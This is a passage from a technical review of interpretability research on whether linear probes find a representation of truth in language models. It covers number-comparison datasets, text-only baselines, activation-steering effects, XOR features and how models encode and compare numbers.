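Marks guessed that pooling was the cause. The study had combined larger-than with smaller-than statements, and cities with their negations, into single datasets. Pooling should help in training, according to the toy model, but it hides inversion in testing. A probe that was right about 99 per cent of larger-than statements and 7 per cent of smaller-than ones would average 53 per cent on the pooled set, and would seem to have found nothing. In Marks's own experience with 13B, training on negated statements helped with other negated statements,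 but adding them usually made transfer to ordinary statements slightly worse.

Probes trained on pairs of city claims joined by "and" transferred unexpectedly well. Marks had no firm explanation, but suggested that training on joined claims might make a probe pick out truth rather than "correct statement of factual recall". Comparisons are supposed to test this distinction. The two also agreed that negated statements can separate truth from likely text, but not from what people believe.

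Bürger and colleagues report the clearest numbers on comparisons, which they tested only in an appendix. Their main subject is the two-direction account of negation introduced earlier, in which t_G tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while negation reverses the relation between t_P and truth. They used least squares to fit both directions together to the activations of six kinds of fact and their negations. Most of their results come from layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, where true and false statements were farthest apart.

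A random true statement ranked above a random false one along t_G 98 per cent of the time. Once the variation unrelated to truth was averaged away, the top two principal components accounted for more than 60 per cent of what remained and matched t_G and t_P almost exactly. Without that averaging, the same two components accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not produce a third large component.

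Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD, that reduces each activation to two numbers, its position along t_G and its position along a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. They fit a logistic regression to these numbers, so the cut-off can shift when a statement contains "not". Trained on facts and their negations, TTPD correctly classified 98 per cent of larger-than statements and 99 per cent of smaller-than statements. Ordinary logistic regression on the full activations averaged 90 and 92 per cent.

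These averages cover 30 training runs on different random samples. The standard deviation for TTPD was 1 percentage point, but for logistic regression it was 15 points on larger-than statements and 11 on smaller-than ones. Many directions evidently separate true from false almost equally well on the simple facts, and some of those fail on numbers. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression does worse because it learns the direction and the cut-off at the same time, though they are explaining its errors in general, not those on number comparisons in particular.

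A direction learned from statements without numbers put true larger-than and true smaller-than statements on the same side. The signed difference between the two numbers cannot explain a high score on both sets. Of all the transfer results, this is the best evidence that a model represents relational truth, and that it does so at least partly in the same way as the truth of recalled facts.

Bürger and colleagues also found that true and false comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P. The model does not seem to treat "smaller" as a form of "not larger", and they conclude that it sometimes treats a statement as neither affirmative nor negated. This fits the idea that t_P reflects something like association in recalled facts, since comparisons involve no such association.

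But the result doesn't show whether LLaMA-3-8B also encodes the signed difference. Because t_G and t_P were fitted to facts, a feature that exists only in comparisons would not show up along either. A probe trained on larger-than statements in this model might still classify smaller-than statements the wrong way round, as in LLaMA-2-13B. Transfer was also better than Marks described, but it is unclear whether this is due to the newer model, the wider range of facts or the inclusion of negations. Poulis and colleagues later found that transfer between arithmetic and simple facts varies with the prompt, and usually improves when the prompt tells the model to assess truth.

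### Changing the model's verdict

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain a feature, but the model may not use it. To test whether LLaMA-2-13B and 70B use the directions found by probes, Marks and Tegmark added these directions to the models' activations while the models judged Spanish-English translations. The prompt contained two labeled examples, one true and one false, then the statement to judge and the words "This statement is:". They recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", as in the 2023 version of the experiment.

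They made these edits to a small group of activations that they had identified in earlier copying experiments. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe score as the average for true statements. For a mass-mean probe, the scaled direction is the difference between the two averages.

Their measure is the normalised indirect effect. Let D_true and D_false be the average probability differences for true and false statements without any edit, and let D_edited be the average for false statements after adding the direction. The effect is

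(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If true statements averaged +0.8 and false ones −0.6, for instance, an edit that raised the false ones to +0.1 would have an effect of 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The reverse edit, which turns true statements into false ones, subtracts the direction and swaps the roles of D_true and D_false. The results for mass-mean directions are below.

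| Training set | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger-than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger-than and smaller-than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions from number comparisons change the 70B model's verdicts on translations about as well as directions from cities do. Subtracting them makes the model label true translations false slightly more confidently than it labels false ones false. Including smaller-than statements in the training data makes almost no difference.

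In the 13B model, adding smaller-than statements improves the probe's accuracy on translations but cuts its effect on the model's verdict from 0.71 to 0.26 in one direction and from 0.79 to 0.53 in the other. Logistic regression and contrast-consistent search also have weak effects on the combined set, between 0.07 and 0.17. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

In the toy model, the larger-than direction runs from (−a, −b) to (a, b) and the combined direction from (−a, 0) to (a, 0), so both push the activation equally far along the truth axis. If the signed difference had no bearing on translations, the two effects should be equal, as they are in 70B. In 13B, however, removing the part that reverses between the two comparison sets also removes most of the false-to-true effect. Either that part contains more than the order of two numbers, or the two-feature picture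 is too simple for 13B.

Marks and Tegmark found that a probe that includes the reversing part classifies translations worse than one without it. This is evidence against the guess that 13B handles "smaller" partly as it handles "not". If it did, the reversing part would include something the model uses to judge ordinary affirmative sentences, such as translations, and including it should make the probe classify them better.

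The fitting method matters more for these effects than for accuracy. Mass-mean directions had larger effects than the alternatives in seven of the eight conditions that Marks and Tegmark compared, often by a wide margin, although all the probes classified translations about equally well. In the 13B model, the logistic regression direction from cities had a false-to-true effect of 0.13, compared with 0.77 for mass-mean. Many directions can separate true statements from false ones without affecting the model's true-or-false output much.

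The direction from likely and unlikely text is a serious problem for the 13B results. Its training data contain no true or false statements, yet its false-to-true effect of 0.70 matches that of the larger-than direction. Truth and probability are so closely correlated in the translations that making a false translation seem more probable may be enough to change the model's verdict. This is less of a problem for the 70B results, at least when the edit makes the model treat true statements as false. In that case, the likelihood direction has an effect of 0.27, and the comparison directions have effects slightly above 1.

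All these edits were scored on translations, so number comparisons were used to find directions, but the model never judged them during an edit. The missing experiment would add a direction learned from cities while the model judges "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one". Both statements are false, but the first number minus the second is negative in one and positive in the other. A direction for truth should push the model towards "TRUE" on both, whereas a direction for the signed difference should push it towards "TRUE" on the first and "FALSE" on the second.

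## How far the wording alone gives away the answer

Beating chance shows little about a probe when the words of a statement already predict whether it is true. Garg set a higher baseline by training classifiers on only the text of the statements that Marks and Tegmark had published. Without using a language model, these classifiers classified 99 per cent of the larger-than statements correctly. A probe that does equally well on those statements may therefore have extracted nothing from the activations except which number words appeared and where.

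### The floor, the ceiling and the gap between them

Garg compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, such as the sequences of words and letters in a statement. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anything could reach from the full input. The probe's own accuracy then translates into the share of the gap that it recovers:

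share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 if it only matches the floor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and less than 0 if it falls below the floor.

For a continuous target T and a simple description O, the floor is the share of T's variance that O explains, 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T). The ceiling is the same quantity with the full input in place of O. For yes-or-no targets such as truth, Garg uses accuracy instead.

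The ceiling matters because a probe's score can fall when the data become less informative, even if the representation is as good as before. Garg trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which both reference points have exact values. When the studies became noisier, a probe's score for one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

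Nobody can calculate the ceiling for truth this way, because the training sentences don't contain the knowledge needed to place a city in its country. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make a probe's share look smaller. The share may also look too large, because a better text classifier might raise the floor. Garg therefore treats the results for truth as approximate.

The model computes its activations from the text, so the text determines everything they contain. The floor measures how much a classifier can learn from the text using only the probe's training examples. Any probe performance above the floor has to come from the model's knowledge or computation.

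### Why the words suffice for one relation

To estimate how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true, Garg turned each statement into counts of its words, its pairs of neighboring words and its sequences of two to four characters, giving less weight to those that occur in many statements (TF-IDF). Garg then trained a linear classifier, two classifiers that combine many small decision trees, and a small neural network on these counts, and kept whichever did best on a held-out part of the training data.

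| Dataset | Accuracy from text alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Larger-than | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Smaller-than | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Spanish-English translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Assorted claims written by GPT-3 | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |

The city statements are at chance by design because Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones. A statement ending in "China" is therefore no more likely to be true than any other. The 0.65 for translations is harder to explain, though its interval nearly reaches chance. The score probably doesn't come from Spanish words that resemble their English meanings, because the selected classifier was linear and could not detect whether two parts of a sentence match.

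Comparisons can't be balanced this way. Fifty-one is the smallest number on the list, so all 44 larger-than statements that begin with it are false. Half of those that begin with seventy-five are true, as are all of those that begin with ninety-nine. The kth smallest number is larger than k − 1 others, so (k − 1)/44 of the larger-than statements that begin with it are true.

A classifier that uses only the first number does best by giving the more common answer for that number. If the first number is k, the classifier is right about k − 1 or 45 − k of the 44 statements, whichever is more. Over all 45 numbers, it gets 1,496 of 1,980 statements right, or 75.6 per cent.

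Using both numbers closes the rest of the gap. Single words are not enough for this, since "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" contains the same words as its mirror image. But pairs of neighboring words reveal the order. In this sentence "one" comes just before "is", so it belongs to the first number, and "seventy" comes just after "than", so it belongs to the second. A linear classifier can then compute the signed difference in two parts:

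tens: (both tens words added) − 2 × (the tens word after "than") = 130 − 140 = −10

units: 2 × (the units word before "is") − (both units words added) = 2 − 5 = −3

The total is 61 − 74 = −13. This assumes that the software splits "sixty-one" at the hyphen. If it doesn't, the pair "sixty-one is" identifies the first number directly. Each of the five tens words and nine units words needs one weight on its own and one in a pair, so 28 weights are enough to separate all the true statements from the false ones.

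The classifier can learn from the labels that seventy is more than sixty. Larger-than statements with "ninety" after "than" are mostly false and those with "fifty" there are mostly true, and an 80 per cent sample has about 1,600 statements to learn from. A probe on a model's activations can learn the same weights as long as the activations preserve the number words and their positions. The model doesn't need to represent number size, let alone truth.

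With a floor of 0.99, the share recovered is also useless as a measure, because a probe with an accuracy of 1.00 would score 1 and one with 0.98 would score −1. Garg compares the raw accuracies in such cases and concludes that probes trained and tested on a single comparison set show little beyond what the text alone gives away.

A different split could lower the floor. If every statement containing "ninety" were in the test set, a text classifier would have learned no weight for that word, whereas the language model's training data would have included it many times. Garg's results on other data suggest that this could work. For the release dates of songs, films and books, the floor is only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, possibly because the split keeps all the works of one creator together. But the floor for locations in New York City was still 0.33 with a similar precaution, so grouping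 does not guarantee a low floor.

### The floor when the dataset changes

Garg also trained text classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, as Marks and Tegmark had done with probes. The classifier trained on larger-than statements had an accuracy of 0.00 on smaller-than statements. The word "smaller" was not in its training data, so it had no weight for that word. It therefore gave each smaller-than statement the same answer as the larger-than statement with the same numbers, and that answer is always wrong.

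This gives the published probe accuracies on the same test a second reference point. The 0.07 in LLaMA-2-13B is close to what a classifier gets from number words alone. The 0.55 in LLaMA-2-70B is far above that, so the 70B probe must respond to something that depends on the relation word, even though it does little better than guessing. Garg rightly doesn't calculate what share of the gap between floor and ceiling the probe recovers here, because with a floor of 0.00 and a ceiling of 1, the 70B probe would seem to recover 55 per cent when coin flips would recover 50.

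The text classifier trained on cities scored 0.35 on negated cities, also below chance. Garg attributes this to memorization. The negated set repeats every city and country with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorized "Paris, France, true" gets the negated version wrong. The mass-mean probe in LLaMA-2-70B scored 0.37 on this test. Memorized pairs might explain some of that low score, though the 13B probe, which could have memorized the same pairs, scored 0.75.

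When trained on both comparison sets and tested on translations, the text classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97. The probes closed (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent, of the gap between the text classifier and perfect accuracy. Results were similar for training on cities and their negations and testing on negated translations, where the text classifier scored 0.50 and the probes closed 92 per cent of the gap in 13B and 98 per cent in 70B. The text classifier's scores rule out shared wording as an explanation for the transfer, but they were almost certain to be at chance whatever the probes found, because comparisons of number words share almost no vocabulary with sentences such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'".

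### How much weight the floors can bear

Garg's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Garg, an independent researcher, used AI coding agents for part of the analysis and reports checking their output. The probe accuracies come from the published results, not from new runs. These limitations cast little doubt on the floors for comparisons, because the near-perfect scores within each set and the reversal between sets follow from how Marks and Tegmark built the statements. Anyone can recompute both from the public data without access to a model.

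Other researchers have also begun to report text-only baselines for targets other than number comparisons. Some of these targets are nearly as predictable from words as larger-than statements are. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word statistics ranked a random toxic text or jailbreak attempt above a harmless one between 90 and 98 per cent of the time. For sentiment, the figure was 83 per cent, compared with 97 for a method that uses activations, because the meaning of a phrase such as "not bad" depends on how its words combine. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports text baselines only 1 to 3 points below the probes for one model and 3 to 8 points for another.

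The gap between probes and text baselines is wider for some other targets. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. Word statistics reached 54.6 per cent, and a probe on the model's input layer, before any computation, scored almost the same. By Garg's formula, with a ceiling of 100, the first probe recovers about a fifth of the gap between word statistics and perfect accuracy. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for the steps in a model's written reasoning beat the text baseline overall in all three models. The exception was the step of breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

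*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) comes closest to a transfer test. Its text classifier, trained on synthetic conversations, did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

### A limit of 75 per cent on mixed statements

Mixing larger-than and smaller-than statements makes a harder test for linear probes. As the first section showed, a probe that adds one term for each number and one for the relation word can classify at most three quarters of the statements correctly, even if the number terms encode the numbers' order perfectly.

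To see why, take any two numbers in a fixed order and write both statements about them, one with "larger" and one with "smaller". Exactly one of the two is true. The numbers contribute the same amount to both scores, so only the relation word can make the scores differ. Suppose that "larger" adds more than "smaller". The larger-than statement then always gets the higher score. When the first number is larger, that is the right way round, and both statements can fall on the correct side of the cut-off. When the second number is larger, it is the wrong way round, and at most one of them can. Each case covers half of the mixed data, so the limit is (2 + 1)/4, or 75 per cent. (If "smaller" adds more, the argument runs in reverse, and if the relation word adds nothing, the accuracy is exactly 50 per cent.)

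A probe reaches the limit by classifying every larger-than statement correctly and labeling every smaller-than statement "false". To do better, it needs a feature that represents the relation word multiplied by the order of the numbers, with each coded as +1 or −1.

Garg's linear text classifier has essentially the same limit. The words "is" and "than" separate the relation word from the numbers, so no pair of neighboring words and no four-character sequence includes parts of both. Decision trees, however, can learn a rule such as "if the word is 'smaller', reverse the answer". Garg's procedure selected decision trees for the mixed training set, though the preprint gives no accuracy on held-out mixed statements. Truth may therefore remain quite predictable from the text after mixing, but mixing prevents a linear probe from assembling the answer from separate traces of the words.

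The TTPD classifier of Bürger and colleagues, which also applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the activation, easily exceeds this accuracy in LLaMA-3-8B. So that model's activations contain a feature that combines the relation word with the order of the numbers.

### Products that nobody needs

Such a feature might still have little to do with truth. In January 2024, Marks described a strange finding in a LessWrong post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is. The truth of a comparison is the XOR of "the relation word is 'smaller'" and "the first number is larger".

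Rohin Shah, a co-author of a Google DeepMind paper on contrast-consistent search, had suggested that models often make exclusive-ors linearly readable, even without an obvious use for them. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to refute it. He took statements about cities and their negations, put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations over the full stop. A probe could predict whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in a sentence, though this information has no obvious use for the model. In every case Marks tried, probes for exclusive-ors were perfect or nearly so.

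If models automatically represent the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features, a probe that passes the mixed test may have found only a by-product. The activation would contain the relation word, the order of the two numbers, and the exclusive-or of these two features. That exclusive-or would match the true/false label perfectly even if the model never used it.

The comments under the post contain several replies. The simplest is that the effect may be less general than it seemed. One commenter tried a similar experiment on another model, combining Alice or Bob with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on each feature, but reached at most 75 per cent on the exclusive-or. That is the same limit as before, so a probe could reach it without any exclusive-or in the activations. (The commenter described the result as preliminary.)

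Another commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that an activation needs at least about 2^(n/2) entries for every exclusive-or of n features, including those of three or more, to be linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 entries, which would allow at most 24 features, and the model surely represents more. But making exclusive-ors of two features readable is well within this limit, and the objection depends only on those.

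Othello seems to provide a counterexample, although the evidence comes from a much smaller network trained only on moves in that board game. In Garg's reanalysis, a linear probe was 99 per cent accurate at telling whether a square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When the categories were empty, black and white, a linear probe was only 74 per cent accurate, below the 80 per cent that a classifier reached using who had placed each disc. On an occupied square, the color follows from an exclusive-or-like combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The network presumably represents whose turn it is, since that nearly always follows from the move number. If so, it represents both facts, but a linear probe can't easily read their combination.

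Shah himself replied that he expects the features a model relies on to vary more strongly in its activations than accidental combinations of them. Marks's plots partly fit this. "Not" lies along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their exclusive-or becomes visible only from the sixth on. Shah also pointed out that a model can rely on an exclusive-or as a feature. In the question pairs of contrast-consistent search, for instance, truth is an exclusive-or of the correct answer and the answer given.

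By this standard, the objection is stronger against the 13B results than the 70B ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, true and false comparisons separate in the top two principal components, which would be surprising if the separation were an accidental by-product. In LLaMA-2-13B, the top two components show the order of the numbers instead. However, comparisons vary in very few ways, so even a weak feature could appear in the top two.

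Transfer also depends on how prominent each feature is. Marks calculated that if a feature and its exclusive-or with a second feature were equally strong, a probe trained while the second feature stayed constant would rely equally on the first feature and the exclusive-or. Its accuracy would drop to 50 per cent once the second feature changed. This is the square case of the rectangle in the earlier sections, and the 0.55 from larger-than to smaller-than statements in LLaMA-2-70B is close to it. In Marks's own experiment, truth probes trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but probes trained on ordinary statements worked less well on negated ones. The model apparently combines truth with "not" more strongly than it does with a name. "Smaller" changes the truth value of a comparison much as "not" changes that of a factual statement, so it could plausibly behave like "not".

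It is unclear why probes can read exclusive-ors that the model does not need. Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which erases what the model has learned but keeps many of its statistical properties, and concluded that chance alone did not explain this. Fabien Roger passed artificial data through ten random layers and found that exclusive-ors can emerge without training if the features are stored redundantly. Another suggestion is that features interfere with each other. If the same parts of the model carry both "Alice" and "not", the presence of one slightly changes how the model encodes the other, and a probe can detect the change.

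A control within the comparison data would help settle how much this matters. A researcher could train a linear probe on the exclusive-or of "the relation word is 'smaller'" and "the first number is odd", which the model has no evident reason to compute. If that probe were as accurate as the one for truth, high accuracy on mixed comparisons would be weak evidence that the model represents relational truth. If its accuracy stayed near 75 per cent, the objection would be much weaker.

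### What transfer to facts adds

Probes trained on comparisons transfer to translations, which suggests that they find more than a number-specific feature. An accidental exclusive-or of "smaller" and the order of two numbers would be number-specific. A probe that found only this feature should perform at chance on translations, because two unrelated directions in a space with 5,120 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.014.

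These probes could still use the accidental feature alongside a shared one. The transfer from facts to comparisons in LLaMA-3-8B avoids this problem, because a classifier trained without comparisons can only use a feature shared by both kinds of statement. Wording cannot explain its accuracy either. Garg did not calculate a floor for this case, but a text classifier that has learned nothing about number words would give the same answer to a comparison and its mirror image, so it would get half of them right.

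The common feature could still be something looser than truth, such as whether the parts of a sentence fit together. The model would have to combine "not" with the association between a city and a country for a negated fact, and combine "smaller" with the order of two numbers for a comparison. Both combinations are exclusive-ors. If the model represents both results along the same direction, a single feature covers both, which the exclusive-or objection does not account for.

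## How a model works out which number is larger

A model has to work out the order of two numbers before it can combine that order with the word "smaller". To do so, it must encode each number and compare the two. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and with digits rather than number words. Their results still help show what a probe trained on comparisons could be detecting.

### Number size along a line

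Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained a linear regression to predict each number's logarithm from the activation at its last digit. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, though in the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B the regression mostly picked up how many digits a number had. By layer 10, its predictions were close to the true values. A small neural network did no better than the regression, so the encoding seems to be nearly linear. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a similar result in Mistral-7B for a mix of decimals and scientific notation.

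When numbers range from tens to billions, predictions can correlate closely with the true values and still be imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1 per cent of the true number. Neighboring numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine differ by 1 to 2 per cent. A regression this imprecise would therefore order most pairs in Marks and Tegmark's datasets correctly but could get the closest ones wrong.

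A number's value also stays readable at later tokens in the question. If this holds for comparisons, both values are readable at the closing full stop, where a linear probe could subtract one from the other.

Although a number's value can be read from a model's activations, the model may not use it at all. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on 5678 + 1234 and replaced some of its activations with those from a run in which the first number was 9999. Replacing the activation at one digit changed only that digit's contribution to the answer. For example, replacing the activation at the 6 raised the answer from 6912 to 7212, as if the question had been 5978 + 1234. The activation at a digit also encodes the value of all the digits so far, such as 123 at the "3" of "1234", but the model apparently didn't use that value. Replacing activations at the words between and after the numbers, where the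 values were still readable, had almost no effect.

They had more success when they intervened on the representation of the answer. They found the direction that encodes the size of the sum, and when they pushed activations along it in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer 73 per cent of the time. This shows that a direction for log-magnitude can affect the model's output, but not that the model relies on the log-magnitude of the numbers it is given, or that it would do so when comparing them.

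### Digits on circles

The digit-by-digit effect makes more sense if the model stores a number as separate digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for such an encoding in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained probes that map an activation to a point on a circle for each digit, with digit t at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the probes recovered every digit of a new number 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. When Levy and Geva wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20 per cent, though base 5 did better. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number recovered the exact value less than 1 per cent of the time.

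Llama 3 has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its input doesn't force it to process these numbers digit by digit. The probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words, which were not in their training data. This matters for the larger-than and smaller-than datasets, where all numbers are written as words.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's representation by half a turn in layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit without carrying, so rotating the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. Trying to produce a specific number by moving the activation along a linear direction for number size worked less than 1 per cent of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that the digit circles have a greater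 causal effect on the output than the size encodings found earlier, though they allow that a model may hold several encodings at once.

However, requiring an exact match is a harsh test of a log-magnitude encoding. An encoding that is off by a few per cent will rarely produce exactly 325, but it can still distinguish 325 from 700. Both teams also made their edits while the model was doing addition. Editing one of two numbers while the model judges which is larger would show more directly what comparison depends on.

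Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. If the model compared noisy estimates of size, it should make most of its mistakes on pairs that differ in the units, which are at most 9 apart, and almost none on pairs that differ in the hundreds. The error rates were 6 per cent for units, 3 per cent for tens and 8 per cent for hundreds. This is good evidence against the idea that the model compares numbers by size alone. It also fits Marks and Tegmark's observation that LLaMA-13B separates true from false statements no less clearly when the numbers are close than when they are far apart.

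### Jumps and distance effects

In people, the difficulty of comparing two numbers depends on their size. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer in which Stanford students picked the larger of two single-digit numbers. The students were slower and made slightly more mistakes when the numbers were close together, which psychologists call the distance effect. The size effect is that people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9, although both pairs are one apart. The ratio effect, which combines the two, is that people slow down as the ratio of the smaller number to the larger approaches one. A mental number line with a logarithmic scale would produce all three effects.

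Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effects in language models. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, they found all three in the models' representations of numbers. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports them even in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. The model has not compared anything at that point, so these effects describe how it encodes numbers. Its answers may not show them. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3's confidence about which of two numbers was larger was so high that no distance effect could appear, but when it compared the sizes of animals, its confidence rose with the difference in size.

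Cacioli found that the scale jumps where numbers gain a digit. For each number from 4 to 20, Cacioli averaged a model's activations over several sentences containing the number, then measured the distance between every pair of averages. On a smooth logarithmic scale, this distance would depend only on the ratio of the two numbers. In all six models, at every layer in the main analysis, the distances were better fitted by a formula that adds a fixed amount when one number has one digit and the other has two. The improvement in fit was several times larger at the step from 99 to 100. There was no jump at 15 and at most a slight one at 150. Llama 3 showed the jump at 10 even though its tokenizer encodes "9" and "10" as one token each, so a change in the number of tokens cannot be the whole cause.

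The jump also appears in the models' answers. When Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, four of the five instruction-tuned models were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. They preferred the right answer more strongly when one number was below 10 and the other was not than when both numbers were on the same side of that boundary, with the ratio between them unchanged. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli pushed activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. The model's confidence changed by 0.621 at layer 5 but only 0.018 at layer 16, although the jump is more pronounced in the middle layers. The model may therefore use an encoding at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to see.

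*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was right only half the time on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, although it was one of four models that scored at least 99.9 per cent in Cacioli's tests. The scoring may explain the conflict. Cacioli's models strongly favored the first option, so Cacioli presented each pair in both orders to correct for this. Across both orders, a model that always picks the first option is right exactly 50 per cent of the time on its raw choices, even if its scores favor that option more strongly when it is the larger number.

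### What each encoding makes easy to compare

If a model represents numbers along a line by their logarithms, it can compare two numbers with a single subtraction. The result, log x − log y, has the same sign as x − y. Its size depends on the ratio x/y, so numbers whose ratio is close to 1 are easy to confuse.

Digit circles have the opposite strengths. A weighted sum of a point's two coordinates rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so no single direction puts the digits 0 to 9 in order. On the circle, 9 is as close to 0 as it is to 8. To compare two numbers, the model must use a nonlinear step to rank the leading digits, then move to the next pair if they are equal. But it can compare close numbers just as reliably as distant ones, because telling 1 from 2 takes the same precision in the units digit as in the hundreds digit.

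| Pair | Difference in log-magnitude (base 2) | What settles the order digit by digit |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 99 | 0.96 | The tens |
| 121 and 171 | 0.50 | The tens, after a tie in the hundreds |
| 81 and 82 | 0.018 | The units, after a tie in the tens |
| 99 and 100 | 0.014 | The number of digits |

The jump at 100 would help with the last pair, 99 and 100. They are almost equal in log-magnitude, and a model that compared only first digits would rank 99 above 100. A separate signal for the number of digits avoids both problems, but it cannot help in the larger-than and smaller-than datasets, where every number has two digits.

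The digit scheme works well for number words, because the tens words alone decide most of the pairs in those datasets. A probe that orders the pairs correctly could therefore rely on digits, log-magnitudes or both. What it relies on may also depend on context, because a string such as 911 can be a quantity or a label. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found signs that these two readings compete in the similarity judgments six models gave for pairs of numbers.

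### Completing a span of years

The most detailed account of the comparison step is for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with only 12 layers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave it prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. Over 10,000 prompts, the total probability of valid endings exceeded that of invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points. Probability rose abruptly just after the starting year.

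Each layer of GPT-2 contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information at a single token. Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible for the comparison. They replaced the starting year with one ending in 01, but fed the altered prompt to only one component, along one route to the output. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will then raise the probability of years after 01, so years such as 1715 become more likely. If the output barely changes, the component doesn't matter along that route.

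The search found seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to the last two digits of the starting year and copy them to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs do the comparison. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the probability of years later than the starting year, while the one in layer 11 mostly favors the first 50 years after it. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output reduced performance by 14 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for patching its routes through the other MLPs.

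Hanna and colleagues then fed the 01 prompt to the whole model except this circuit. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, close to the original 81.7. When they gave the 01 prompt only to the circuit, the difference dropped to −36.6 per cent. The circuit therefore produces most of the probability difference, and the rest of the model cannot replace it.

The model compares years by adding together the effects of many neurons. Each neuron favors some end years over others in a fixed pattern, and the starting year changes only how strongly it does so. Because the correct cut-off moves with the starting year, no single neuron can make the comparison alone. In layer 10, adding the effects of just the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons already produces a rough version of "later than".

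The activations entering these MLPs are ordered by starting year, as one would expect if GPT-2 compared sizes, but removing the main dimensions of this ordering hardly affected performance. Removing everything a linear probe could read about the year from the heads' output reduced the probability difference only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. As with Mistral's running values in addition, a model does not necessarily use a size that a probe can read easily.

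The circuit appears to make a separate yes-or-no comparison for each possible end year. The prompt contains no second number to subtract, and Hanna and colleagues found no component that encodes a difference. They note that the MLPs could work as a lookup table that stores a memorized list of later years for each starting year. They think GPT-2's ability lies between memorization and general arithmetic.

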